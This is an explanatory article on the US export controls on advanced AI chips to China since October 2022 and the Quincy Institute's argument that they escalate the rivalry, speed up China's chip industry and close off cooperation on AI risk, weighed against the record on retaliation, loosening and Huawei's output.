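# The Quincy Institute and Responsible Statecraft's case against US chip export controls on China

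## The chip controls and their critics at the Quincy Institute

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce issued export controls that restrict sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Export controls forbid companies to sell listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The United States has controlled exports of sensitive technology since the early Cold War, but *A Seismic Shift*, by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the 2022 rules "the most expansive export control action in decades".

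The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, favours diplomacy over military dominance and publishes an online magazine called Responsible Statecraft. Its scholars argue that the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China, and the wider policy behind them, do more harm than good.

### AI chips and the machines that make them

An AI chip is a processor built to do many calculations at once. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large grids of numbers. Most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known AI chips, including the A100 and H100. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei sells a rival line called Ascend.

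A large AI model needs many chips. Fortune (2023) put the number of Nvidia chips behind OpenAI's ChatGPT at 10,000, and the chips in such a cluster must also pass data to one another quickly. Compute is the total processing power available to a developer or a country. A government that limits a rival's supply of chips therefore limits the rival's compute, and with it the size of the models the rival can train and the number of users it can serve.

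Nvidia designs chips and sends the designs to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, whose plants build up circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. Lithography machines project the pattern of each layer onto the wafer, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. The industry classifies the finished chips by "process node", a label in nanometres. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* gives the rule of thumb that the smaller the node, the more advanced the chip.

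Very few companies make the machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of lithography tools for the smallest nodes. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate many of the remaining steps. An advanced plant needs equipment from most of them, so two or three governments can stop it from opening or expanding by blocking exports. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the 2022 policy as a deliberate use of this concentration while China still depended on suppliers in the United States and a few allied countries.

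### What the October 2022 controls did

The rules on the chips themselves drew the most attention. Commerce required a licence for any chip bound for China if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, came to at least 4,800 and its link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 fell just inside the ban. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A chip with the same arithmetic speed but a slower link fell outside the ban, and Nvidia soon designed one for Chinese customers. The company had some warning, since it and its competitor AMD had disclosed a first round of restrictions on 1 September, five weeks before what CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls "the complete picture".

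Commerce also restricted chipmaking equipment, requiring American suppliers to get a licence before equipping Chinese plants that made processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre node or below, or memory chips past comparable limits. The rule did not cover older chips, such as those used in cars and washing machines. Officials would deny licences for Chinese-owned plants by default.

Another provision required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents, companies under US law and anyone on US soil, to get a licence to support production at those same advanced plants, even if no American product was involved. For example, an American engineer could no longer service a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese plant without the US government's permission.

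The controls also reach beyond US borders through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad if American technology, software or machinery was used to make them. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American machines, so TSMC could not make a chip above the threshold for a Chinese customer, although neither company was American. Gordon (2022), in *U.S. aims to cripple China's ability to make advanced chips*, reported this reach in the first days of the controls, along with a fall in the shares of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

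The rules covered foreign-made chips but left out most foreign-made chipmaking machines, so a Chinese plant could still buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron if their governments allowed it. Washington issued the rules without waiting for a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. According to a legal bulletin on JD Supra, talks with both countries were still going on afterwards, and Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge, expected a deal soon. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023. Commerce has since revised the American rules several times, most recently in November 2026, when it moved to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

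### The official reasons

In the rule, Commerce said it aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips itself, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. The reasons were partly military. Supercomputers help engineers design nuclear weapons and missiles, and officials expected AI to speed up military planning and guide autonomous weapons. Officials also cited human rights, because the Chinese state uses AI to watch its own population.

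US officials say the controls also cover civilian buyers because no one can be sure the chips will stay with them. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes a Commerce official who said in October 2023 that the Chinese government was trying to divert civilian computing and AI technology into military supercomputing programmes and surveillance. A data centre can train a shopping assistant one month and a targeting system the next, and an inspector who counts the chips will see no difference.

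The remaining reason was broader. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave it in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule. He said earlier governments had kept to a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He rejected that approach for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, saying, "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, treats this as a major change of strategy.

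Suppose, to illustrate the change, that the best chips double in performance every two years. Under a sliding scale set two generations back, Chinese buyers can always get chips a quarter as good as the best, and those chips improve as the frontier moves. If the limit is instead fixed at the best chip of 2022, Chinese buyers start level with the frontier but fall to half its performance after two years, a quarter after four and an eighth after six, even if the controls are never tightened. The October 2022 thresholds were fixed in this way.

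Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces Sullivan's view to the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, which called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some of the officials who later worked on the controls took seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. After ChatGPT appeared, that concern spread among senior members of the administration. A few years' lead in compute is worth a great deal of lost trade and ill will if the first country to build such a system gains a lasting advantage, but it is worth much less if AI spreads through the economy slowly, as electricity did. Much of the later dispute over the controls is about which of these outcomes is more likely.

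The administration insisted that the measures were narrow and not meant to hold back China's economy. Many specialists with no tie to Quincy disagreed at the time. In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2022) saw an attempt to fatally undermine China's ability to make advanced chips. The CNAS article says the controls were "designed to freeze" that ability. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, go further and list China's "broader economy" among the intended targets. Quincy's scholars therefore share a fairly common view when they describe the controls as an effort to hold China in place. They disagree with the policy's supporters about what that effort will lead to.

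### The institute and its magazine

The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft opened in 2019. It is named after John Quincy Adams, who as secretary of state in 1821 warned his country against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy". It belongs to the restraint school of foreign policy, whose supporters want fewer wars and military commitments and more diplomacy. It calls US dominance through coercive force "neither possible nor desirable".

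The institute also calls itself transpartisan, and its early funding supports that description. Foundations of George Soros, a leading donor to liberal causes, and Charles Koch, a leading donor to libertarian and conservative ones, helped start it. The institute publishes its donor list and conflict-of-interest policy on its website. This disclosure matters more in this debate than in most because the controls reduce chip companies' revenue and protect some AI companies, and both groups lobby.

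Responsible Statecraft is the Quincy Institute's magazine of news and commentary. Its writers include staff and outside contributors from the left and the right. A September 2023 institute newsletter, for example, lists a piece on Taiwan by an intern and another on Ukraine by a staff reporter. The magazine carries a standing notice that its authors do not necessarily speak for the institute, so its articles are evidence of their authors' views. The numbered briefs, papers and policy notes by the institute's fellows are a better guide to its own position, though these also carry their authors' names.

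### Who argued what, and when

Jake Werner, a historian of China with a doctorate from the University of Chicago, supplied the central argument. He was a research fellow at Quincy when he first made it and now directs its East Asia program. In November 2022, six weeks after the controls came out, he published an essay in The Nation on why US-China relations had collapsed. The following March, before he turned to chips, he challenged the Biden administration's talk of a global struggle for democracy in *What Biden means when he says we're fighting 'global battle for democracy'* (2023), published in Responsible Statecraft. He called the slogan powerful among American leaders and dangerous abroad.

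Werner took up the chip controls in September 2023 in the Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*, which he published with a companion brief on what should replace the Biden administration's China policy. He distinguishes between two things that officials both call "competition". Competition in his sense is rivalry within a shared space where both sides remain and the loser can try again. Exclusion is an attempt to push the rival out of that space so that it can no longer compete. He lists eight ways the Biden administration was excluding China, from subsidy rules to a steel agreement with Europe, and introduces the chip controls with the words "perhaps most provocatively".

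Werner calls the controls a "blockade" and says they prohibit US persons from contributing "in any way" to any Chinese company's ability to develop advanced chips. This overstates the rule, which required licences and did not restrict older chips, though the practical difference was small for a Chinese-owned plant above the thresholds. He also writes that the blockade "does not loosen as the technology advances", which accurately describes the policy Sullivan announced when he gave up the sliding scale.

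The Commerce Department tightened the controls five weeks after the brief appeared. Werner had written that every exclusion leaves gaps, which then call for more exclusion. In 2024, *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, an article for the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, quoted the line with approval.

From late 2024, most of Quincy's writing on technology came from Denis Simon, a non-resident fellow who specializes in Chinese science policy and teaches at Duke University. In October 2024, he and Werner took part in a public discussion of whether "science and technology exclusion" was building toward conflict. That December, Commerce extended its controls to more foreign-made tools and to the memory chips that AI processors need. The same month, *Bridging the Divide* (Cohen and Simon 2024) called for a new agreement on scientific cooperation to succeed the one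 the United States and China signed in 1979.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that led many people to ask whether the controls were working. Simon's next papers continued to focus on laboratories and universities. In June, *China Science and Technology Relations 2.0* (Simon and Applebaum 2025) warned that suspicion was cutting Americans off from Chinese research just when they had most to learn from it. In November, *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner 2025) argued for "smart openness", which meant guarding sensitive fields and keeping the rest open.

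President Trump loosened the chip controls a month later, when he agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In March 2026, Simon (2026) extended the argument to talent in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. He argued that America's edge has been its capacity to attract and keep foreign talent, and that policies meant to weaken China erode it. But in a May 2026 essay for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, he also expected technological competition to last for years and accepted that both countries have legitimate security interests to protect.

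That same month, Werner returned to the economic side in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*. He argues that shutting China out deprives American firms of revenue, rivals worth learning from and contact with the best engineers in their field. He proposes inviting Chinese investment under strict conditions. His examples are batteries, robots and electric cars. He does not extend the reasoning to chips, where it may not apply, because China is ahead in batteries but behind in advanced chips.

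The Quincy case against the chip controls is thus largely an application of a general theory of exclusion, with Simon's work on science beside it. Werner argues the point about escalation at length. The points about China's chip industry and about AI risk are thinner in these writings, and other critics of the controls have developed them further. Put as claims about cause and effect, the case comes to this:

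- The controls escalate the rivalry, because Chinese leaders take them as an attempt to keep their country permanently subordinate, and each round of retaliation strengthens those on both sides who want confrontation.
- The controls speed up China's own chip industry, because they give its government and companies a pressing reason to design and make at home what they used to buy abroad.
- The controls close off cooperation on AI risk, because two governments that each expect the other to use technology against them will not share what they know about its dangers or trust each other to keep to common limits.

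## How exclusion is said to escalate the rivalry

In his Quincy Institute brief of September 2023, Jake Werner asks why some rivals, such as Coke and Pepsi, keep to rules while others, such as the Sinaloa and Jalisco drug cartels, turn to violence. He argues that rivals keep to rules when the rules protect something they both want to preserve. A soft-drink company that loses market share this year can win it back next year, as long as the market still exists. Its competitor knows this, and so has less reason to strike first. Werner thinks the usual explanation, that some competitors respect norms and others flout them, only restates the question.

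Werner finds two such shared stakes in US-China relations. From 1971 until the end of the Cold War, both governments wanted to contain the Soviet Union. From the early 1980s, both also wanted to build a global market economy. That project began to fail after the 2008 financial crisis, when growth slowed and Chinese companies started to challenge American ones directly. By his account, then, the shared stake was already weak when the US imposed chip controls.

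### From chips to the Communist Party's legitimacy

Werner accepts that exclusion can work against a rival that is weak or no longer cares about the contest. China is neither, and he thinks the chip controls threaten its leaders in two ways.

The first threat is economic. Since 2008, much of China's growth, government revenue and household savings has depended on a property bubble. Chinese leaders hoped to deflate it slowly while high-tech industry replaced it as the source of growth. A policy that tries to freeze Chinese chipmaking at its 2022 level blocks what Werner calls the economy's "escape route".

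The second threat is political. The Communist Party bases its right to rule on having ended a century of foreign domination and made people richer. The United States threatens both achievements when it enlists Japan and European countries to hold back Chinese industry.

Politics inside each country then makes the rivalry worse. Chinese officials who favour confrontation can point to the controls as proof that the United States will never accept China's success. In Washington, people build careers on designing further restrictions. Each side also sees its own measures as defensive. When China partly banned purchases from the American memory-chip maker Micron in May 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called it "plain and simple economic coercion". Werner cites the remark because Micron's troubles followed from the American chip controls, which Raimondo's own department had written.

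In the last step of the argument, restrictions lead to more restrictions. Each one leaves gaps, and Werner compares closing them to an empire conquering land to protect its border, which leaves it with a new border to protect.

He wavers on how strong a conclusion to draw. In the brief's summary, he writes that exclusion from an important field "necessarily leads to conflict", but in the body he writes of a much higher likelihood of violence. In its announcement, *Exclusion Is Driving the U.S. and China Toward War* (2023), the institute called direct conflict inevitable unless the relationship changes course. Three years of evidence can't settle whether conflict is inevitable, but it can show whether the intermediate steps happened.

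The brief's evidence for the legitimacy step is suggestive at best. In March 2023, five months after the controls, Xi Jinping, unusually, accused the United States by name of "containment, encirclement, and suppression". But he had many grievances besides chips, and Werner himself lists eight kinds of exclusion. Werner also thinks Xi exaggerated, and that the Biden administration wanted a permanently subordinate China, not a broken one. American officials did give Beijing some grounds for suspicion. Steinfeld (2025), a law-journal note on the controls, quotes another line from Jake Sullivan's September 2022 speech, that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their battlefield capabilities over time.

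### Do the rules keep growing?

The claim about gaps is the easiest to check, because Commerce publishes its rules and Nvidia publishes the specifications of its chips.

Nvidia got around the October 2022 rule by slowing the link between chips. It cut the A100's link to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the more powerful H100, which became the H800. The H800 scored about 15,800 on processing power, where the limit was 4,800, but it was legal because of its slower link.

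In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link condition, which ended sales of both chips. It also barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and added a measure called performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have matched a banned chip's power by combining several small ones that each fell below the limit.

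Nvidia then designed the H20, which shows how closely a company can work to a formula. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has an area of about 814 square millimetres:

- Score: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The new rule covered a chip with that density if it scored 2,400 or more, and a chip scoring only 1,600 if its density reached 3.2. The H20 was 32 points below the 2,400 limit and 0.3 below the 3.2 density limit.

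The revision closed one gap but left another, because its formula did not account for memory. The H20 could read from its memory faster than the H100 could, which matters a great deal for running a finished model because the chip has to fetch the model's numbers repeatedly as it generates an answer.

In December 2024, the Commerce Department restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, its register of foreign buyers who need a licence for American goods. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, warned that Chinese companies had stockpiled so much beforehand that the rules might already be partly obsolete. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *U.S. Allies' Export Controls*, count four far-reaching updates to the controls in the Biden administration's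 last months. The broadest was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have extended the controls to most of the world. According to ITIF's *Balancing National Security and Economic Competitiveness in AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule capped chip exports country by country and required licences.

In 27 months, a rule about sales to China had become a plan to ration chips worldwide, much as Werner's argument would suggest. Some people who had sympathised with the original policy were uneasy too. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS joined Werner and Simon for the Quincy Institute's October 2024 discussion. Sullivan had promised a "small yard" of controlled technologies behind a "high fence". According to a CNAS commentary in The New York Times that December (2024), the small yard "made sense at first" but had not stayed small.

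Others argue that the later rules were needed because the first ones were too cautious. Welch and Schneider discussed the December package with the chip analyst Dylan Patel and with Gregory Allen of CSIS, and compared the controls to Swiss cheese. The argument is surely right about the A800. If Commerce had left out the link condition in 2022, Nvidia could not have sold that chip, and much of the 2023 revision would have been unnecessary. But probably no first draft could have anticipated every shell company and rented data centre.

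### The loosening of 2025 and the Nvidia scandal

The Trump administration then tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In May it said it would not enforce the diffusion rule. In July it reversed the H20 decision. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

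The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, which the first rule had banned. Its performance score is more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20. Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, remained banned. In effect, Washington had returned to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned, with Chinese buyers about a generation behind.

The blockade loosened, which refutes the stronger form of Werner's claim. He expected the interests that gain from exclusion to drive the escalation by themselves, and gave little weight to companies that lose money from it. Nvidia had a great deal to lose and lobbied against the controls.

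By late 2026 the rules were growing again, prompted by allegations that large numbers of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese users through Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) sets out the public case. In November 2023, three weeks after Commerce tightened its rules on Chinese-headquartered buyers, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singaporean entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it.

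Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time. He said he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally. Nobody has publicly established how many chips did, or what Nvidia knew. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, sees at least a "massive compliance failure".

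A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in a data centre abroad without breaking any rule. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. One specialist told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen such an arrangement before. Press reports had described Commerce as the more lenient side in an argument within the administration.

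The rule took effect on 19 November. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million points of combined performance. That is the output of about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. Singapore's government responded that it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

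McGuire has already identified another gap in the American rules, which do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. He expects Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year. One would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months, and another would ban exports of the most advanced lithography machines that China can still buy.

A weaker version of Werner's claim, that export controls create pressure to close their gaps, is well supported. Even an administration that wanted to sell chips to China came under this pressure. But the pressure came from an alleged smuggling operation, and closing loopholes doesn't necessarily lead to conflict. To show that the controls escalate the rivalry, Werner needs evidence that Beijing retaliates and Washington responds in turn.

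### China's retaliation

Werner called China's response at the time restrained and predicted that the restraint would not last. He listed export restrictions on two minor metals used in chips, the partial ban on Micron, and regulatory obstacles such as the refusal to approve Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower. Harithas and Schumacher's (2024) guide to the controls also describes a pattern of action and reaction between the two governments.

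| Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for exports of gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on lithography machines, three days earlier |
| October 2023: licences for exports of graphite | The second round of US chip controls, three days earlier |
| December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The third round, one day earlier |
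| April 2025: licences for exports of seven rare earths | Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | A US rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries, ten days earlier |

The first three rows support Werner. In December 2024, when no new tariff fight was under way, Beijing went from requiring licences to an outright ban within a day of the American announcement. A week later it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Chip controls do provoke retaliation, which grew harsher over those 18 months.

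China's most damaging measure, the export licensing it imposed on rare earths in April 2025, was clearly a response to Trump's tariffs. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Beijing imposed the licences together with a retaliatory tariff. The H20 ban cannot have caused them, because Washington informed Nvidia of it five days later. Critics are therefore wrong to cite that spring's rare-earth shock as a result of the chip controls.

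China's October 2025 rare earth controls are a less clear-cut case. Commerce had just extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which brought in thousands of subsidiaries. China responded with controls on foreign-made products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chipmaking. These closely resembled the foreign direct product rule, which Washington had applied to Taiwanese factories in 2022. China was retaliating against export controls, though not against a chip rule as such, and it did so after months of tariff conflict in which it had learned how much leverage it had.

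Later events fit Werner's theory poorly. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended their latest measures for a year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already said that the July decision on the H20 was part of a bargain over magnets. Retaliation had won concessions, and each side's ability to hurt the other broke the cycle for a while, though Werner thought only a shared project could.

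How long that lasts is uncertain. The day after the November 2026 rule appeared, Stuttaford (2026) asked in *Nvidia*, a National Review post, whether Beijing would retaliate and suggested that rare earths might become an issue again.

### Whether the conflict has deeper causes

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University and the American Enterprise Institute, thinks Werner is wrong about the causes. In their Quincy Institute debate, *Is U.S.–China Conflict Inevitable?*, though, neither believed that the diplomatic visits of 2023 had steadied the relationship.

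Beckley had set out his view that August in an essay for Foreign Affairs. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Forget about a US-China detente* (2023), he traces the rivalry to incompatible ideas of international order. Beijing wants large powers to dominate their own regions, while Washington wants to protect smaller countries and draw them into open trade. Neither can reassure the other without giving up some of its power to hold the other to account. In a longer extract, reposted by Vandenbroeck, he calls the two countries "enduring rivals" and recommends deterring China soon while avoiding concessions that would disturb favourable long-term trends. On this view, selling more chips would strengthen an adversary without creating lasting goodwill.

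Beckley has also criticised the theory behind calls for re-engagement. In an extract published by the John Locke Foundation, he traces these calls to defensive realism, the view that states mostly seek security and often clash because they fear one another. His criticism only partly applies to Werner, who puts as much weight on slow global growth as on fear, since governments can fight over a market that has stopped growing even if they understand each other perfectly.

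The historical record partly supports Beckley. Three years before the chip controls, Segal (2019) found that Chinese officials and analysts widely agreed that American technology policy aimed at containment. A study by DigiChina, a Stanford project, found that both governments were expanding export controls and security reviews before the 2020 election. China's industrial plan for advanced technology, Made in China 2025, dates from 2015. The moderator of a Quincy panel held during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 also described the tensions as long-standing (Quincy Institute, *Trump Returns to Beijing*, 2026).

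This is consistent with Werner's account, in which exclusion began with the Obama administration's alarm about Huawei. Trump's later restrictions cut Huawei's smartphone sales by about 80 per cent in a year. If Chinese officials already suspected containment in 2019, they had some reason to. But if events before October 2022 caused much of the hostility, the chip controls caused less of it, and a government could expect to gain less by lifting them.

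In *Rivalry Is a (Bad) Choice*, Larison (2023) objected that Beckley's argument frees hawks from responsibility for the confrontations they help create. He argued that governments in a rivalry persuade themselves they have no choice, even though alternatives exist that would not sacrifice core interests. Beckley does believe that choices matter. On a podcast with the historian Arne Westad (Gluck, Beckley and colleagues, 2024), he argued that the surest way to prevent war in the short term was for the United States to win the security competition. Westad was more worried by the resemblance to the years before the First World War.

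The loosening of 2025 does not settle which explanation is right. If exclusion drives the hostility, relief should have softened Beijing's behaviour. Instead, within weeks of the H20 decision, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, which seems to favour Beckley's view that the causes lie deeper. But Washington had offered the chips during a trade war, three months after banning them, and there was every sign that it might ban them again. A Chinese official who believed everything in Werner's brief would still have had good reason not to rely on them.

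## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

The argument that the controls have backfired, by pushing China's chip industry forward, has four steps.

1. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips, or fear losing them, buy Chinese ones.
2. Those orders, together with state money, pay for research and new plants at Chinese chipmakers.
3. Chinese chips improve until they can compete with American ones.
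4. American companies lose sales in China, and with them some of the money that pays for their next products.

In his May 2026 policy note, Werner asserts only the last step. He writes that leaving the Chinese market "constricts vital revenue streams needed to finance future innovation". He adds that American companies protected by tariffs feel less pressure to innovate and lose sight of what their Chinese rivals are doing. His evidence includes a remark by Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who called test-driving cars in China "humbling". He does not apply the argument to chips.

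Other critics make the full argument about chips. According to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, keeping Nvidia and AMD out of China leaves the market to Chinese chipmakers, and buyers who would have preferred American chips pay for the replacements. An article in Tech Policy Press names Huawei as the main beneficiary and argues that the controls helped convince Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency "was no longer optional".

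This claim is in tension with Werner's argument about escalation, in which the controls alarm Beijing because they block its way out of the property bubble. If the controls were strengthening Chinese chipmaking, Beijing would have less reason for alarm. The two claims could both be true if the controls hurt China first and help it later, but then much depends on how long the benefit takes to arrive.

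### Orders for Huawei

Chinese buyers have moved towards Chinese chips. Huawei's Eric Xu claimed in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), but this is weak evidence because Nvidia was selling so little there. DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia is stronger evidence (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

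The October 2022 controls can't have created China's ambition to build its own chip industry, because the state began funding it long before then. Beijing set up its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in September 2014. According to an Asia Society commentary in favour of the controls, China has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the effort and lost billions to waste and fraud. Washington had also already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

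The controls may have made private Chinese companies more willing to use domestic chips, though. In 2021, a Chinese cloud company had little reason to accept a worse chip and rewrite its software for it. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while Huawei's chips use CANN. Switching is slow and expensive, and ITIF points out that developers who have switched once may not want to switch back. This is probably the strongest part of the critics' case, because it describes a lasting change that state money alone had failed to bring about. Some analysts who take the security case for controls seriously also see an effect. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive.

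But more orders produce more chips only if the manufacturer has spare capacity, and Huawei doesn't. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed a shortage of components. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, describes "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, another customer who can't get Nvidia chips mostly makes the wait longer. The extra demand still has some effect, because the higher price gives Huawei more profit to reinvest, but manufacturing is what limits Huawei in 2026.

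### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei was once closer to the frontier than it is now. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, Chris McGuire said that Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC manufactured, was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world in 2019. By McGuire's account, after Huawei lost access to TSMC, it made no AI chips until 2024, when it produced one that was substantially worse. Its best chip in 2025, the 910C, packaged two processors together and performed slightly below Nvidia's H100, which was then three years old. Many of those processors had come from TSMC illegally.

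Huawei now depends on SMIC, which has to make advanced chips with older lithography machines. The Asia Society commentary estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and that its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is about a third of TSMC's.

McGuire used the two companies' published plans to estimate how far apart they would be in 2027:

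- Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million AI chips that year.
- Its best chip would have about 26 times the performance of Huawei's best.
- Huawei would therefore need about 7.5 million × 26, or roughly 200 million chips, to match Nvidia's total output of computing power.

The calculation assumes that both companies make only their best chips. McGuire admits this is probably wrong, but the gap between the companies is so large that the assumption hardly affects the conclusion. Press reports at the time expected Huawei to make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026.

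Huawei's outlook has improved a little since then. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) cites a report that the company will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year. The US Commerce Department had put its 2025 output at 200,000, so production may more than triple, although some of the 2026 chips are each weaker than the 910C. Huawei has also brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. McGuire had expected Huawei to reach the H100's level at the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia, and the new schedule would shorten that gap to a little over four years. The factor of 26 doesn't change, because he was already comparing Nvidia's 2027 chip with the 960.

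Even so, Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher who supports the controls, puts the 750,000 chips at less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 chips, and Huawei says it will soon link as many as 100,000. ITIF thinks Huawei's critics pay too much attention to single chips. McGuire partly agrees, saying that US government analysts assumed China could combine chips without losing performance. But he objects that a system with five times as many chips uses up a small supply five times as fast. Phone chips use the same scarce SMIC capacity, and Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million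 Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

China is further behind in chipmaking equipment than in chips. A Foreign Policy In Focus commentary that calls the chip war a failure puts China's self-sufficiency in this equipment at 13.6 per cent in 2024, against a target of roughly 50 per cent for 2025. It also accepts that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic in February 2025, when he told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70 per cent across the whole chip supply chain by 2028.

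### What Beijing did when the chips came back

The US policy reversals of 2025 are close to an experiment. If Chinese companies buy domestic chips because they lost access to American ones, restoring access should bring them back to Nvidia and slow China's effort to develop its own.

Chinese companies wanted to buy Nvidia's chips again, but their government stopped them. After Washington cleared the H20, Beijing discouraged purchases, then barred companies from buying Nvidia's chips in September 2025. It also held back purchases of the much better H200, which Trump agreed to allow that December. As of May 2026, Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials worried partly about cybersecurity and partly that a flood of American chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers.

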